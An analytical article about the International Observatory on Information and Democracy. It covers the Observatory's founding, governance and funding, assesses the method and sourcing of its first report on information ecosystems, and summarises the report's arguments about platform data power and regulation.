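# The International Observatory on Information and Democracy and its first global assessment report

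## How the Observatory was set up and who runs it

The International Observatory on Information and Democracy reviews published research on how news media, artificial intelligence (AI) and the commercial use of personal data affect democracy, and summarises it for governments and the public. It does no original research. Its founders modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body for which thousands of unpaid scientists periodically assess climate research. The Observatory's first report, *Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy* by Mansell, Durach and colleagues (2025), came out in January 2025 and cites more than 1,600 sources. An "information ecosystem" consists of the people, practices, values and technologies that produce and spread information, along with their social, political and economic setting.

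The Observatory belongs to the Forum on Information and Democracy (the Forum), which eleven civil society and research organisations founded in Paris in 2019. The Forum exists to implement the International Partnership for Information and Democracy (the Partnership), a non-binding agreement in which states commit themselves to democratic principles for the global information space. The first states signed it in New York on 26 September 2019, and more have joined since. The Forum's *Countries approving partnership* listed 57 in July 2026, among them Brazil, India and the United States, but the French Foreign Ministry's *International Partnership for Information and Democracy* (2025), which the ministry last updated in March 2026, still lists 47.

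### Why the founders wanted an IPCC for information

Ángel Gurría, a former secretary-general of the OECD (an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies), gave the reasoning in an introduction to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Observatory on Information and Democracy Feasibility Study* (2022). He argued that cooperation between states needs shared ideals and a shared understanding of reality. The Partnership had supplied the ideals, but governments still had no shared understanding of how online information works and how it affects democracy.

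The planners found that research on online information was booming but fragmented. Sociologists, lawyers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists studied the same platforms with different methods, and their starting points could lead them to radically different advice on regulation. Governments, campaign groups and technology companies all drove parts of the work. The planners also suspected that funding skewed research towards the problems of rich countries, especially the United States, and towards harms over benefits. Governments could turn to the IPCC to learn what was settled on climate change, but they had no similar body for online information.

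The other leading figure in the project was Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School. She is best known for the term "surveillance capitalism", which she uses for the business of extracting data about people's behaviour and profiting from it. In her introduction to the feasibility study, she wrote that surveillance capitalism "has failed any reasonable test of responsible global stewardship". One of the project's two leaders had therefore publicly judged a central question before the Observatory reviewed any evidence. The planners expected people to see any analysis in this field as potentially partisan, and they relied on the Observatory's governance to show that its work was not.

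### From announcement to launch

The Forum announced the Observatory at a summit in New York on 24 September 2021, and in November it named a "prefiguration group" to plan it, co-chaired by Gurría and Zuboff. The Partnership then had 43 members. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *7 prominent figures join Angel Gurría, Shoshana Zuboff* also lists the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa, the BlackBerry founder Jim Balsillie and an OECD director, Elsa Pilichowski, as members of the group. The French and German foreign ministers welcomed the project. The group was due to report in the first half of 2022 but published its study that September, when the Partnership had 45 members. The study's list of the group does not include Pilichowski.

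In May 2023 researchers signed *The global call of 100 researchers to contribute to the International Observatory*, which the Observatory on Information and Democracy published with 103 names. They asked governments, companies, academics and civil society to cooperate with the new body. They also had a practical interest in it, because platforms were refusing to release crucial data, they wrote, and the Observatory could help push for access. Eight of the signatories later joined the project, five on its steering committee and three as rapporteurs, the researchers who draft its chapters, so their signatures, at least, were not outside endorsements.

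Applications for the steering committee opened on 2 June 2023. More than 100 people from 38 countries applied, and 42% of them were women, according to the Observatory on Information and Democracy's *Closing of the call for nomination*. The prefiguration group picked 19 people and the Forum's board confirmed them. The Forum published the names on 15 September in *19 Internationally Renowned Experts Join Steering Committee of the International Observatory* (2023). The Partnership had 51 members at the time. The committee included Frances Haugen, an expert on social media algorithms; the Oxford historian Timothy Garton Ash; and Helani Galpaya, head of the Sri Lankan research organisation LIRNEasia.

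The first research cycle began on 12 October 2023 in Kyoto, at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting on internet policy. Members of the committee presented three themes: AI, media in the digital age, and data governance. All three dealt with misinformation (false or misleading information spread without intent to deceive) and disinformation (spread with that intent). According to the session report (IGF, 2023), Nnenna Nwakanma, a digital policy specialist from Côte d'Ivoire, complained of a "panic wave" of regulation. Jeanette Hofmann, a Berlin political scientist, wanted governments to build on existing research instead of chasing new rules every year.

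A month later, 52 Partnership states reaffirmed their support at the Forum's annual summit. The planners had hoped to publish the report in September 2024, but it appeared in January 2025. Its foreword gives the number of Partnership states as 55, while its methodology appendix still gives 52.

### Three functions, one of them postponed

The feasibility study set out three jobs for the Observatory. It would link science and policy through a standing exchange in which officials brought questions relevant to actual or planned regulation and researchers reported what the evidence showed. It would publish a synthesis of research every two years that also described the gaps. And it would become a rating agency for technology companies.

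The rating agency, the boldest of these ideas, would score each company on how its algorithms affect democracy and how well they comply with democratic principles. The Observatory's staff would also compile an overall score for policymakers on the state of the information space, using the judgements of local experts in each Partnership country. Raters would need information on what data an algorithm uses, large samples to audit, the technical capacity to audit them, and provisions on intellectual property in trade agreements.

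None of this was available in 2022. Companies held most of the data researchers needed. Some researchers who did get access signed contracts that let the company approve their work before publication, a practice for which the planners singled out Facebook. Companies also used the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as a pretext for sharing less. Even good platform data usually lacked users' age, income or education, which makes it hard to tell who is affected by what. The planners concluded that the agency would have to wait "until all conditions" were in place. They still tentatively scheduled a first test of the rating criteria for late 2023 or early 2024, which suggests they expected these problems to be resolved fairly soon.

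At the Kyoto launch, the organisers still described the rating agency as a possibility for later, and a brochure the Observatory issued in late 2024 still mentioned three functions. By August 2026, its home page listed only two, the research synthesis and the link to policy. The Observatory can therefore report what others have found out about the companies, but it cannot inspect their systems itself. The planners also put off an online resource centre for researchers until the second or third cycle.

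### Who appoints, advises, drafts and approves

The Forum's board makes the final decisions on strategy, money and staff. Under the 2022 plan, it had 11 unpaid members elected by the Forum's general assembly. The Forum's *Our community* page listed ten members in November 2026, with Thibaut Bruttin, the secretary general of Reporters Without Borders, as chair.

A stakeholder advisory group recommends themes and gives feedback at key stages, but makes no decisions. Governments and about a dozen technology companies, some of which run very large platforms, take part formally through this group. The steering committee supervises the report and, according to the Observatory's brochure, has the power to validate the themes, the method, the panels' analyses and the final text. Mansell and colleagues describe a lighter role, in which the committee shaped the report through feedback on the method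 and drafts, but governments do not vote on the wording in either account.

Three research assessment panels, made up of volunteer researchers, gathered and summarised the literature. The rapporteurs turned this material into chapters, and a small permanent staff ran the process. Several of these arrangements differ from what the planners intended.

| | Plan (September 2022) | First cycle |
|---|---|---|
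| Steering committee | 10 to 12 members, appointed by the Forum's board | 19 members, chosen by the prefiguration group and confirmed by the board |
| Stakeholder advisory group | Five sub-groups: researchers, states, regulators, civil society, companies | Three sub-groups: states and regulators; research and advocacy; companies |
| Expert groups | Four or five working groups, which write the chapters | Three panels, which collect and summarise sources for the rapporteurs |
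| Choice of experts | Steering committee | Permanent staff |
| Final report | September 2024 | January 2025 |

Most of these changes look like ordinary adjustments to a tight budget and a large field, but the change in who chose the experts matters more. The planners had written that everyone with a stake in the Observatory would examine who selects the knowledge it relies on, and how. They gave the selection of experts to the steering committee and wanted the permanent staff to have no influence on the substance of the work. Instead, the staff sent a call to the advisory group and other contacts, then chose about 60 panel members based on expertise, publications, region and gender balance. There is no evidence that they favoured a particular view, but an outsider who wants to know why these 60 people were chosen has to trust the staff's judgement, which the original design tried to avoid.

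The planners had considered other ways of running the Observatory. They rejected an enlarged steering committee with strategic powers because it would have lacked political weight. An assembly of the working groups' experts had the same weakness, and the planners doubted that researchers were the right people to approve budgets. They also considered an assembly of states, with other organisations as observers, and a mixed assembly of states, scientific bodies and campaign groups. Either would have given governments a direct say, but the planners thought such a large body would be too slow to meet and make decisions.

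Another option was for the OECD to act as the Observatory's secretariat, which would have tied the project to an established intergovernmental organisation and given it a route to states outside the Partnership. That would have required a decision by the OECD's 38 members. The Observatory's staff ended up at the Forum instead. This was simpler and avoided a long negotiation, but it left the project without the standing of an OECD secretariat.

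### The people who led the first cycle

Robin Mansell, a professor emerita of media and communications at the London School of Economics, was scientific director and led the team that wrote the report. Rob Procter, a computer scientist at the University of Warwick and the Alan Turing Institute, was lead rapporteur. His writing, advisory and editorial duties covered the whole text.

Five theme rapporteurs worked with them. Flavia Durach, a communication scholar in Romania, and Théophile Lenoir, a doctoral researcher at the University of Milan, covered news media. Gyan Prakash Tripathi, a lawyer and policy analyst in India, and Emily Tucker, who directs a privacy centre at Georgetown Law in Washington, covered data governance. The acknowledgments list only one rapporteur for AI, Matthias Kettemann, a law professor at the University of Innsbruck, although the methodology appendix refers to two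 for each panel.

Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute in the United States, chaired the steering committee. Gustavo Cardoso, a media sociologist in Lisbon, was vice-chair. On the staff, Iris Boyer headed the Observatory and Emma Gruden coordinated the project. Christophe Deloire, the Forum's chair, who had initiated the project, died in 2024, and the report is dedicated to him.

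### Money and volunteers

The feasibility study gives some costs but no total budget. It draws on the accounts of two older bodies, the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. In 2021, secretariat salaries came to US$2 million at the IPCC and US$2.2 million at IPBES, which had another US$1.4 million for meetings. The study proposed starting with a far smaller operation, consisting of a research director, a project coordinator, four rapporteurs, an office, a website and three seminars a year. It estimated travel for one expert to a five-day global meeting at US$3,300, and printing 1,000 copies of a 500-page report at US$25,000.

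They hoped that Partnership states would pay most of this through voluntary contributions, ideally committed for three years at a time. International organisations, private foundations and crowdfunding could add to it. The money would pass through the Forum, because creating a separate trust fund like the IPCC's would have taken too long.

One funder, the Swedish Postcode Foundation, is on record with a sum. Its *Forum on Information and Democracy* lists a grant of 2,940,000 Swedish kronor, a little under US$300,000, for the two years from November 2023. It is unclear how much of the total cost this covered. The grant is less than a seventh of what IPBES spent on its secretariat's salaries in a single year. In the report's foreword, Boyer and Camille Grenier, the Forum's executive director, call the ambition "huge" and the resources "scarce". The late 2024 brochure invited readers to get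 in touch about fundraising needs.

Volunteers filled much of the gap. The planners had always intended researchers to give their time for academic recognition and a chance to influence policy, as they do at the IPCC. The core was the panels' 60 or so members. Mansell, in NordMedia Network's *Rethinking Democracy in the Age of Data*, spoke of a wider circle of more than 300 contributors. Relying on unpaid work is a problem for a project with global aims, since people with secure posts at well-funded universities can most easily do it. The planners wanted to pay for experts' travel partly to get a better balance between regions.

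### Where things stood in late 2026

The Observatory closed its first cycle with an event in Stockholm on 16 September 2025. Grenier said there that later cycles would deepen partnerships with universities and think tanks in the "Global Majority", the Observatory's name for Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich North. *OID in Sweden* (2025), the Observatory's account of the event, gives no date, theme or leader for those cycles. In November 2025 the Swedish research centre Nordicom published a revised version of the report as a book (*New book highlights state of knowledge on information ecosystems and democracy*, 2025).

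In August 2026, the Observatory on Information and Democracy's *About us* page dated the first cycle from October 2023 to December 2025 and listed nothing after it. The page still listed the same 19 committee members, although the 2022 plan had given them a mandate for only one cycle. The newest item on the Observatory's news page was the write-up of the Stockholm event. By late November 2026, the Forum had announced neither a second cycle nor an end to the project.

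The Forum also works on projects outside the Observatory. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *2026 Plan of action of the Partnership for Information and Democracy* (2026) centres on "workstreams", in which governments lead discussions over several months and develop policy proposals. Armenia and Brazil chair one on climate disinformation, and Ukraine and Luxembourg lead another on AI and reliable information. The plan does not mention the Observatory. Since October 2025 the Forum has also had a consultative committee of seven states, created to give governments a stronger role in setting its strategy. This is a shift from the Forum's 2022 design for the Observatory, which kept states in an advisory group, though the committee has no stated part in the Observatory's reports.

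The Observatory describes its reports as biennial, which would put the next one in January 2027. The first took fifteen months from launch to publication, so work on a second at the same pace would have had to begin around October 2025. The Swedish Postcode Foundation understood that the Forum would revisit the first report after eighteen months, a period that ended in July 2026.

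## How the first report was put together

The search for sources took twelve of the fifteen months between the Kyoto launch and publication. The steering committee first set questions and objectives for each of the three themes. It wanted a map of existing research and its strengths and weaknesses, plus ideas for new research and possible government responses.

Mansell and colleagues describe the search in a methodology appendix. The rapporteurs and the scientific director chose keywords such as "deepfake", "news avoidance" and "monopoly", and paired them with terms such as "misinformation" and "information integrity". They searched bibliographic databases and websites for these combinations from October 2023 to October 2024. Mansell also scanned titles and abstracts in 52 journals, covering 2022 and 2023. The journals are mostly in communication, law and computing, with none in economics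 or psychology, although researchers in both fields study the platforms. The scan excluded papers on Covid-19, a major subject of misinformation research in those years, and Mansell and colleagues don't explain why.

Other searches filled some of the gaps. When committee members suggested a topic, such as "news deserts" (places without local news), the team searched for it on Google Scholar, Web of Science and Scopus. Panel members ran their own searches, alone or in groups of two or three. The Observatory also issued two global calls for contributions. The second, launched on 25 January 2024, emphasised the Global South. Rapporteurs also interviewed a few experts, and the acknowledgments list seven of them.

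By October 2024 the team had 3,095 sources in a shared database. (The abstract that Mansell and colleagues deposited at the London School of Economics gives "over 2,700", probably an earlier count.) A rapporteur or Mansell reviewed every entry, and at least two members of the drafting team reviewed each source they selected. They cited 1,664 of the sources, more than half, so much of the selection must have happened earlier, when people decided what to put in the database. The appendix doesn't record those decisions.

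Panel members summarised the evidence and sometimes drafted passages. Two full drafts went to the steering committee and the stakeholder advisory group, and panel members commented on them too. The final draft went to the steering committee for approval.

Some volunteers were more active than others. The panels originally had 60 members, but the acknowledgments list about 40. They single out eight of the 19 committee members for sustained engagement during the editing. The data governance panel was the smallest, with nine members listed, three of whom are also listed on the AI panel.

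### How the team graded its sources

The team gave each cited source one of three quality grades, based on where it appeared, who wrote it and who paid for it.

| Grade | Typical sources |
|---|---|
| High | Independently funded papers in high-quality peer-reviewed journals; books and reports from internationally recognised publishers, organisations or authors |
| Medium | Papers in other peer-reviewed journals, with independent or undeclared funding; books from less well-known publishers or authors; reports that governments, intergovernmental bodies or civil society groups paid for |
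| Low | Reports that companies or trade associations paid for; reports with undeclared funding; blogs and press articles |

Suppose a social media company pays a consultancy for a report on how many of its users see false news. The team grades the report low because the company funded it, then reviews it again to decide whether to cite it and in what context. The team might cite it to show how the company describes the problem, but not as evidence of how big the problem is. If the team does cite it, a footnote names the funder. Medium-graded sources also get this second review. The team kept low-graded sources partly because researchers in some countries can get money only from the government or a private foundation.

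The Observatory on Information and Democracy's feasibility study proposed a stricter rule, which would have excluded academic publications from research programmes funded by major technology companies. The finished report cites some research with such funding, including an article by Ecker and others that lists Google among its funders. The grading scheme has no obvious place for such an article, because it puts company-funded work in the low grade only if it is a report, and its categories for journal papers cover only independent or undeclared funding.

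A bigger weakness is that the grades measure a source's origins and give little indication of the quality of its methods. A poor survey in a prestigious journal could outrank a careful experiment in a trade association's report. The scheme also favours internationally recognised publishers, most of which are in rich countries. Mansell and colleagues did not publish how many sources received each grade, and their footnotes list funders but not grades, so readers cannot tell how much any conclusion depends on low-graded material.

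### What the evidence consists of

Peer-reviewed journal articles make up 43% of the 1,664 citations. Books and chapters account for 20%, reports for 18%, and conference papers, press articles and blog posts for another 18%. About 90% of the sources date from 2015 or later, because the team concentrated on work from 2022 to 2024. Mansell and colleagues complain that recent researchers rarely draw on older studies of propaganda, but their own preference for new work made this neglect harder to correct. Their search closed in October 2024, so by late 2026 the AI material is the most dated part of the report.

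Some of the published statistics are inconsistent. The appendix counts 712 journal articles in one place and 720 in another, a minor discrepancy. It also attributes the 712 to just 132 journals, but in its list of the 20 most-cited journals, the first supplied ten articles and the last only three. By the list's counts, 132 journals could have supplied at most 434 articles. The mistake does not affect the report's conclusions, but a careful check should have caught it.

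The Global North accounts for 65.5% of the sources and the Global Majority World for 22.5%. The other 12% are "global", which means they draw on a reasonably large number of countries in both. The 22.5% is a generous count because it includes any work about the Global Majority World or by authors from there. The team did not systematically check how many of those authors trained or now work in the North. Nearly all the sources are in English, with a few in French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and none in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

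The report covers global questions and mentions countries around the world, but its evidence is much less global. This skew matters little when the report describes a law in India or Brazil, since that takes only a good source on the law. It is a serious problem when the report generalises about how people respond to false news or why they distrust journalists, because what holds in the United States and Europe may not hold in most of the world.

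The authors are open about this imbalance and tried to correct it by using the calls for contributions and the interviews to look for work from outside the North. The Global Majority World's share rose from 15% in May 2024 to 22.5% that October. But leaving out case studies worked against this effort, and the authors acknowledge that case studies of news media outside the North were available.

### A critical review, not a meta-analysis

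Mansell and colleagues call their work a critical review, in which experts search widely, choose what they think matters and weigh it. In a systematic review, researchers fix the question, search terms and inclusion rules in advance, and they record what they exclude so that others can repeat the search. A meta-analysis statistically combines results from many studies into one estimate. Mansell and colleagues state in their appendix that a formal systematic review was outside the project's scope and that they did no quantitative meta-analysis.

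The Observatory on Information and Democracy describes its method less precisely in its publicity. On its home page, it calls its reports a synthesis of "all available research and data (meta-analysis)". The web page for the executive summary by Mansell and colleagues uses "rigorous meta analysis" near the top and "critical review" further down. This loose use of "meta-analysis" probably goes back to the 2022 planners, who wrote of "meta-evaluations" and meant syntheses of existing evaluations. The home page description is wrong because the first report is not a meta-analysis and its 3,095 mostly English sources are not all the available research.

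A regulator might want to know how much a warning label reduces belief in a false post, on average, and how long the effect lasts. A meta-analysis could provide a figure with a margin of error. A critical review can show that some studies found an effect and that others give reason to doubt it, but it cannot estimate the overall size of the effect.

No one can repeat the search either, because the appendix gives only some of the keywords, which the team used "in varying combinations". It also does not list the 1,431 sources that the team collected but did not cite. The Observatory's interactive map, the *Information and Democracy Semantic Landscape*, lets readers explore the cited literature by topic. This is useful because the bibliography is very long, but the map cannot show what the search missed.

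The choice of method was still reasonable. Pooling results requires many studies that measure the same thing in similar ways, but much of the work on information and democracy is legal analysis, political theory, history and interviews. A strict statistical approach would have excluded most of this work, along with many of the questions the steering committee had asked.

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a separate research organisation in Switzerland with a similar aim, used systematic reviews instead. For its *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment* (2023), researchers gathered 4,798 peer-reviewed publications on a single subject, misinformation on social media. They carried out a systematic review of countermeasures, covering 588 of the publications, and a separate meta-analysis. IPIE's *Information Integrity about Climate Science* (Elbeyi,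 Bruhn Jensen and colleagues, 2025) also used a systematic review. This approach still involves expert judgement. According to IPIE's *Our Scientific Panels*, the panels build consensus through meetings and peer review.

IPIE's method suits narrow questions, such as whether a countermeasure works, and its answers are easier to check. The Observatory's method can cover media ownership, human rights law and corporate power together, but readers have to rely more on the authors' judgement. A policymaker choosing between two ways of labelling false posts would do better to start with IPIE.

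### How far the comparison with the IPCC holds

The Observatory does resemble the IPCC in its basic task and its use of unpaid researchers, but most of the other similarities are weak.

The Observatory belongs to the Forum and has no member governments, whereas the IPCC has 195. IPCC governments also approve each summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can soften the wording, but governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. The Partnership's states attended consultation meetings in September 2023 and June 2024 but did not vote on the text. As a result, the authors could criticise governments more freely, but governments can also more easily ignore what they wrote.

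IPCC authors also attach standard ratings to their findings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%, and "high confidence" reflects both the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. The Observatory's appendix describes no such ratings. Mansell and colleagues use phrases such as "research is clear", "evidence indicates" and "some evidence" but never define them. This is probably the most damaging difference, because their stated purpose was to separate what people can be reasonably confident about from what is controversial. It would also be one of the easiest to fix in a second report.

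The Observatory has far fewer resources than the IPCC. According to the Observatory's feasibility study, the IPCC received US$7.1 million from the UN climate convention and US$3.1 million from the World Meteorological Organization between 1988 and 2019, on top of contributions from governments. The Observatory's first cycle had four funders: the Swedish Postcode Foundation, the Ford Foundation, Luminate and the French Foreign Ministry.

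In the foreword, Boyer and Grenier acknowledge a deeper difference from the IPCC, which is that the Observatory deals with "emerging and highly debated issues", many disciplines, scarce evidence and limited access to data. The planners had already suggested the biodiversity body IPBES as a model for setting the work plan, because biodiversity is not defined as strictly as temperature. "Information integrity" is even harder to define. Mansell and colleagues found that researchers use both that term and "misinformation" in different ways without saying so.

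### Did the framing settle some answers in advance?

The briefs for the three themes were not equally neutral. The AI brief covered how organisations use AI to moderate and personalise content, and what this means for rights and democracy. The data governance brief treated AI as an "anti-democratic economic phenomenon", which is a conclusion. Critics could fairly ask how a panel with this brief would have handled evidence against that conclusion.

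Some of the chapter questions have the same problem. Mansell and colleagues ask how big technology companies' strategies "interfere with political deliberation", and why corporate incentives lead to "epistemic injustice", meaning unfairness in whose knowledge counts. In both cases they assume the effect and ask only for an explanation. The search terms also tilted towards harm, because the team combined its keywords with "disinformation", "malinformation" and "hate speech" but with no equivalent terms for benefits.

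Zuboff's introduction to the Observatory on Information and Democracy's feasibility study showed a similar leaning. She condemned surveillance capitalism and wrote that corrupt information is "positively correlated with revenues". A research review should examine whether that is true, and for which companies.

The report draws on several research traditions, including work by scholars who argue that misinformation is a small part of what people read and that its effects are hard to demonstrate. It also covers criticism of its own central term. Some critics argue that calling the information space an "ecosystem" makes its problems look natural and shields technology companies from blame. The drafts went through several rounds of comment, and the advisory group that saw them included technology companies. Mansell writes in the preface that the report does not offer "universally valid grounded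 truths", and invites readers to point out misreadings.

Mansell and colleagues openly favor political economy, the study of how economic and political power shape each other. They argue that researchers who start from inequality tend to identify a wider range of causes than those who start from information's effects on individuals. This view is defensible, but a different team could have weighted the same literature differently. The rounds of comment are only a partial safeguard, because the appendix includes neither the comments nor the authors' responses.

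The report's stated limits add to the concern. Mansell and colleagues mostly left out network infrastructure, cybersecurity, geopolitics and the large literature on unequal internet access. They also left out the microeconomic analysis of digital markets, which tries to measure market power and its effects. This omission is awkward because the report discusses monopoly at length. The framing makes the report's overall judgement on corporate power in particular less reliable than that of a review that had set out to test the charge, though it does not invalidate the studies cited.

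The planners proposed an outside evaluation for the end of the cycle, which could have tested these worries, but the reports on the Observatory's home page do not include one. The project's leaders explained their work in two interviews, neither of which assessed the method. Hendrix interviewed Mansell and Radsch in *Assessing the Relationship Between Information Ecosystems and Democracy's Woes* for the website Tech Policy Press, and disclosed that Radsch sits on its board. The Centre for Media Transition (2025), at the University of Technology Sydney, interviewed Mansell for its podcast and repeated the comparison with the IPCC.

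## What the report says about data and platform power, and what it asks for

Mansell and colleagues trace much of what is wrong with the information ecosystem to the way a few large companies make money from data. These companies record what people do and use those records to sell advertisers access to people's attention. They and others also turn information into private products that institutions come to depend on. Because attention brings in revenue, content that spreads is profitable whether or not it is true.

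### From user data to disinformation

Where digital infrastructure is highly developed, people can hardly avoid leaving records when they travel, see a doctor or open a bank account. Technology companies collect data through their own apps, buy more from other firms and copy whatever they can from the open internet. Google is the main example. Its founders warned in 1998 that advertising might compromise their search engine, but three years later they were selling advertising based on user data. More data lets a company target advertisements better, and the resulting market power makes it hard for rivals to build services that collect less. Mansell and colleagues call this the monopolisation of user data.

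This is the best-documented part of the argument, but the numbers need care. The report cites a book for the claim that Google and Facebook control 70% of the advertising market in the United States and over 65% in Britain, but it doesn't give a year or say whether offline advertising counts. It also says Google's revenue rose by 3,590% between 2001 and 2003, from US$19 million to US$3.2 billion, but those dollar amounts imply a rise of more than 16,000%. It uses "monopoly" loosely, since by its own account four companies largely control how people find and share information online.

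The other monopoly they name is of knowledge, in which companies take information, some of it publicly funded, and charge for access to it. The academic publisher Elsevier, which belongs to the data company RELX, publishes over 500,000 articles a year and had a profit margin of 38% in 2023. It also mines its archive to build products that rank universities and predict which research will succeed, and some universities use these products in hiring. In one study, researchers at 27 institutions around the world tried to open paywalled articles on eye medicine. At 15 they could read fewer than half, and in Pakistan and Ecuador they could read none.

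That study measured the problem directly, though only in one field, but the sourcing elsewhere is weaker. For the claim that 75% of academic research is behind a paywall, Mansell and colleagues cite *The Majority Report with Sam Seder*, an American political talk show, and give a page number, so the reference is probably garbled. They also argue that paywalls help falsehoods spread, because a racist video is free while the article refuting it costs US$37.50. This is plausible, but few people who watch such videos would read a journal article even if it were free, and they cite no evidence that free access changes what people believe.

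The next step is that institutions come to depend on technology companies. If hospitals relied on a Microsoft algorithm to manage care, the company would gain leverage over medical decisions and over any government that wanted to limit its use of data. This example is hypothetical, and much of the evidence that companies plan such lock-in comes from their marketing, which shows what they hope to sell. The report's firmer examples are security agencies that depend on surveillance technology from companies such as Palantir, and news organisations that depend on platforms to reach readers. The report also describes Chinese firms exporting networks that buyers cannot maintain without Chinese help, so the problem is not confined to American companies.

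The last step links the business model to disinformation. Emotional and controversial content holds people's attention, so platforms' algorithms promote it, and influencers and hired propagandists learn to exploit this. On this view, disinformation is an "expected outcome, not breakage", a phrase that Mansell and colleagues quote.

This step rests mostly on theory. The report cites an experiment in which 87% of participants were willing to take jobs creating false or misleading content, and interviews with 19 people about influence operations in Venezuela. These studies show that people will produce falsehoods for money and how they get around a platform's defences, but not how much of a platform's revenue depends on falsehoods or how much less would circulate under another business model. Platforms also have an incentive to moderate, since advertisers sometimes leave those that show their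 advertisements next to hate speech. The report argues that light moderation still pays on balance, but gives no figures. It also notes that partisan and state-controlled media were common long before social media, so advertising based on personal data cannot be the only cause.

### Reduce the harms or change the business

Researchers who accept most of this argument still disagree about the remedy. Some would keep the current business model and reduce its harms. Others believe that large-scale data extraction itself conflicts with human rights.

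Reformers who want to reduce harms start from the benefits of data, for example in medicine and environmental monitoring. A regulator can require a company to audit its hiring software for bias without banning the software. Reformers can also act on a specific harm like this without first showing that data collection drives disinformation. Legal pressure has had some effect. Mansell and colleagues cite evidence that companies changed their behaviour once they had to disclose how they handled data and undergo audits. The GDPR also led Google to simplify its privacy policies and give users more controls. But stricter rules can hurt the people they are meant to help. In 2016 India banned "zero rating", in which some online services do not count towards a customer's data allowance. The ban stopped Facebook from offering poorer users a free but limited selection of services. Mobile operators say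 it also held back cheaper access, and the trade-off is real even though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

The case for restructuring is that individual rights don't address harms to groups. Fog Data Science, an American company, sells police a database with billions of location records from 250 million mobile devices. It buys the data from brokers, who get it from more than 700 apps. Someone who installs one of these apps may think she is trading a little privacy for convenience, but she cannot foresee that the police will search the data, or that the risk will fall mostly on young Black men. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, whom Mansell and colleagues quote, argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how groups of people behave. They can then apply the results to people who never agreed to share their data, so asking each user for clearer consent would not solve the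 problem.

More accurate algorithms would not solve it either, because accuracy does not settle whether a system should exist at all. The report calls fixing such flaws "ultimately a trivial problem" compared with citizens' inability to contest the systems themselves. It presents both positions, but this remark shows that it leans toward the view that citizens' ability to contest systems matters more.

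The dispute depends largely on whether lawmakers can separate the harm from the data collection. A legislature could ban the sale of location data to police and leave targeted advertising alone, which supports the reformers' case. But piecemeal reform looks much weaker if companies find new uses for data faster than legislatures can restrict them, or help to write the restrictions. There is some evidence that companies influence the legislation. The largest technology companies spent close to US$70 million on lobbying in the United States in both 2022 and 2023. Of 14 state privacy laws, all but California's closely follow a model that companies such as Amazon first drafted.

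### Laws, enforcement and misuse

Mansell and colleagues describe several ways of governing the information ecosystem, which differ mainly in who makes the rules and when they apply.

| Type | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies write and apply their own rules | The 2024 AI Elections Accord, a voluntary promise to guard against deceptive AI content | Companies can drop the rules when they cost money |
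| Co-regulation | The law sets duties, and companies work out much of the detail | The EU's Digital Services Act | Regulators need data and staff to check compliance |
| State regulation | The government decides directly | Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods | Officials can use it against critics |
| Competition law | Authorities act after a company has abused its market power | The US case against Google over search advertising | Cases take years |

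The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to fundamental rights. A companion law, the Digital Markets Act, bars the largest companies from favouring their own products.

Legislatures have passed such laws faster than regulators have enforced them. In 2019, the Irish data protection authority began looking into whether Google uses sensitive personal data to target advertisements, but the inquiry stalled, and an investigation began only in early 2024. By the end of 2023, 35 African countries had data protection laws, but a review of AI regulation on the continent found that even existing laws are "seldom applied". The European Commission's team for the Digital Markets Act has far fewer resources than the companies it supervises.

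Between 2011 and 2022, 78 countries passed laws to limit false or misleading information online. Some of these laws promote transparency or media literacy, while others make it a crime to publish what officials consider false. A 2024 study of 32 countries found that 14 let the government decide what counts as "fake news", and concluded that much of the legislation "risks doing more harm than good". Another study, of 11 African countries that had used new or existing laws to punish false statements, found that such laws harmed free expression and failed to stop falsehoods from spreading. Governments that give themselves the power to remove falsehoods also pass it on to their successors, and democracies misuse such powers too. Mansell and colleagues name India and Mexico as examples.

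The report's account of regulation stops in late 2024, and parts of it are now out of date. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the report's main example of the American approach. In Europe, the AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a university place. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay matters most where automated systems discriminate in hiring or welfare, a problem the report discusses, and less for social media feeds, which come mainly under the Digital Services Act. Mansell and colleagues had already cautioned that the practical effect of both laws was unclear.

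### Community control of data

Since governments are often slow or compromised, Mansell and colleagues also look at what people can do without them. Individuals can use encrypted messaging or leave the dominant platforms. Indigenous groups and other communities can collect their own data, run their own platforms and set principles for how others use data about them. Cities can demand data policies that meet local needs. National options include data cooperatives, whose members decide together who may use their data.

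There is little evidence on how well any of this works. A long table in the report sets out who can act, how and for what purpose, but gives no results. For countermeasures against false information, by contrast, the report reproduces another team's ratings of how well each one works and how easily it can expand. Much of the research it draws on for the options in the table is ethnographic and describes how people get around algorithms, sometimes only temporarily. This research can show that an alternative is possible, but a city could not use it to judge whether a data cooperative would do more good than, say, a better-staffed regulator.

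The report acknowledges that many of these projects do not aim to grow large enough to challenge the big companies. It values them partly as a form of democratic practice, because they let people question how others use their data. That is a reasonable defence of small projects, but such projects do not help the billions of people who will go on using the large platforms.

### Guidance without "specific recommendations"

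Mansell and colleagues say they make no specific recommendations, but they do tell policy makers what they "must" or "need to" do. In their view, governments need laws that define illegal content and make companies explain how they moderate and personalise what users see, and governments need to enforce those laws. Before legislating against false information, governments should ask whether a law is the best tool, who will define falsehood and whether an independent body will oversee the decisions. They should also consult the groups that a bad policy is most likely to harm.

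The report's advice for companies is similar. Platforms should publish moderation data in a standard format that outsiders can audit. The report also passes on suggestions that platforms reward constructive exchanges and let users choose how their feeds rank posts. AI developers "must collaborate" with policy makers on ethical guidelines and transparency.

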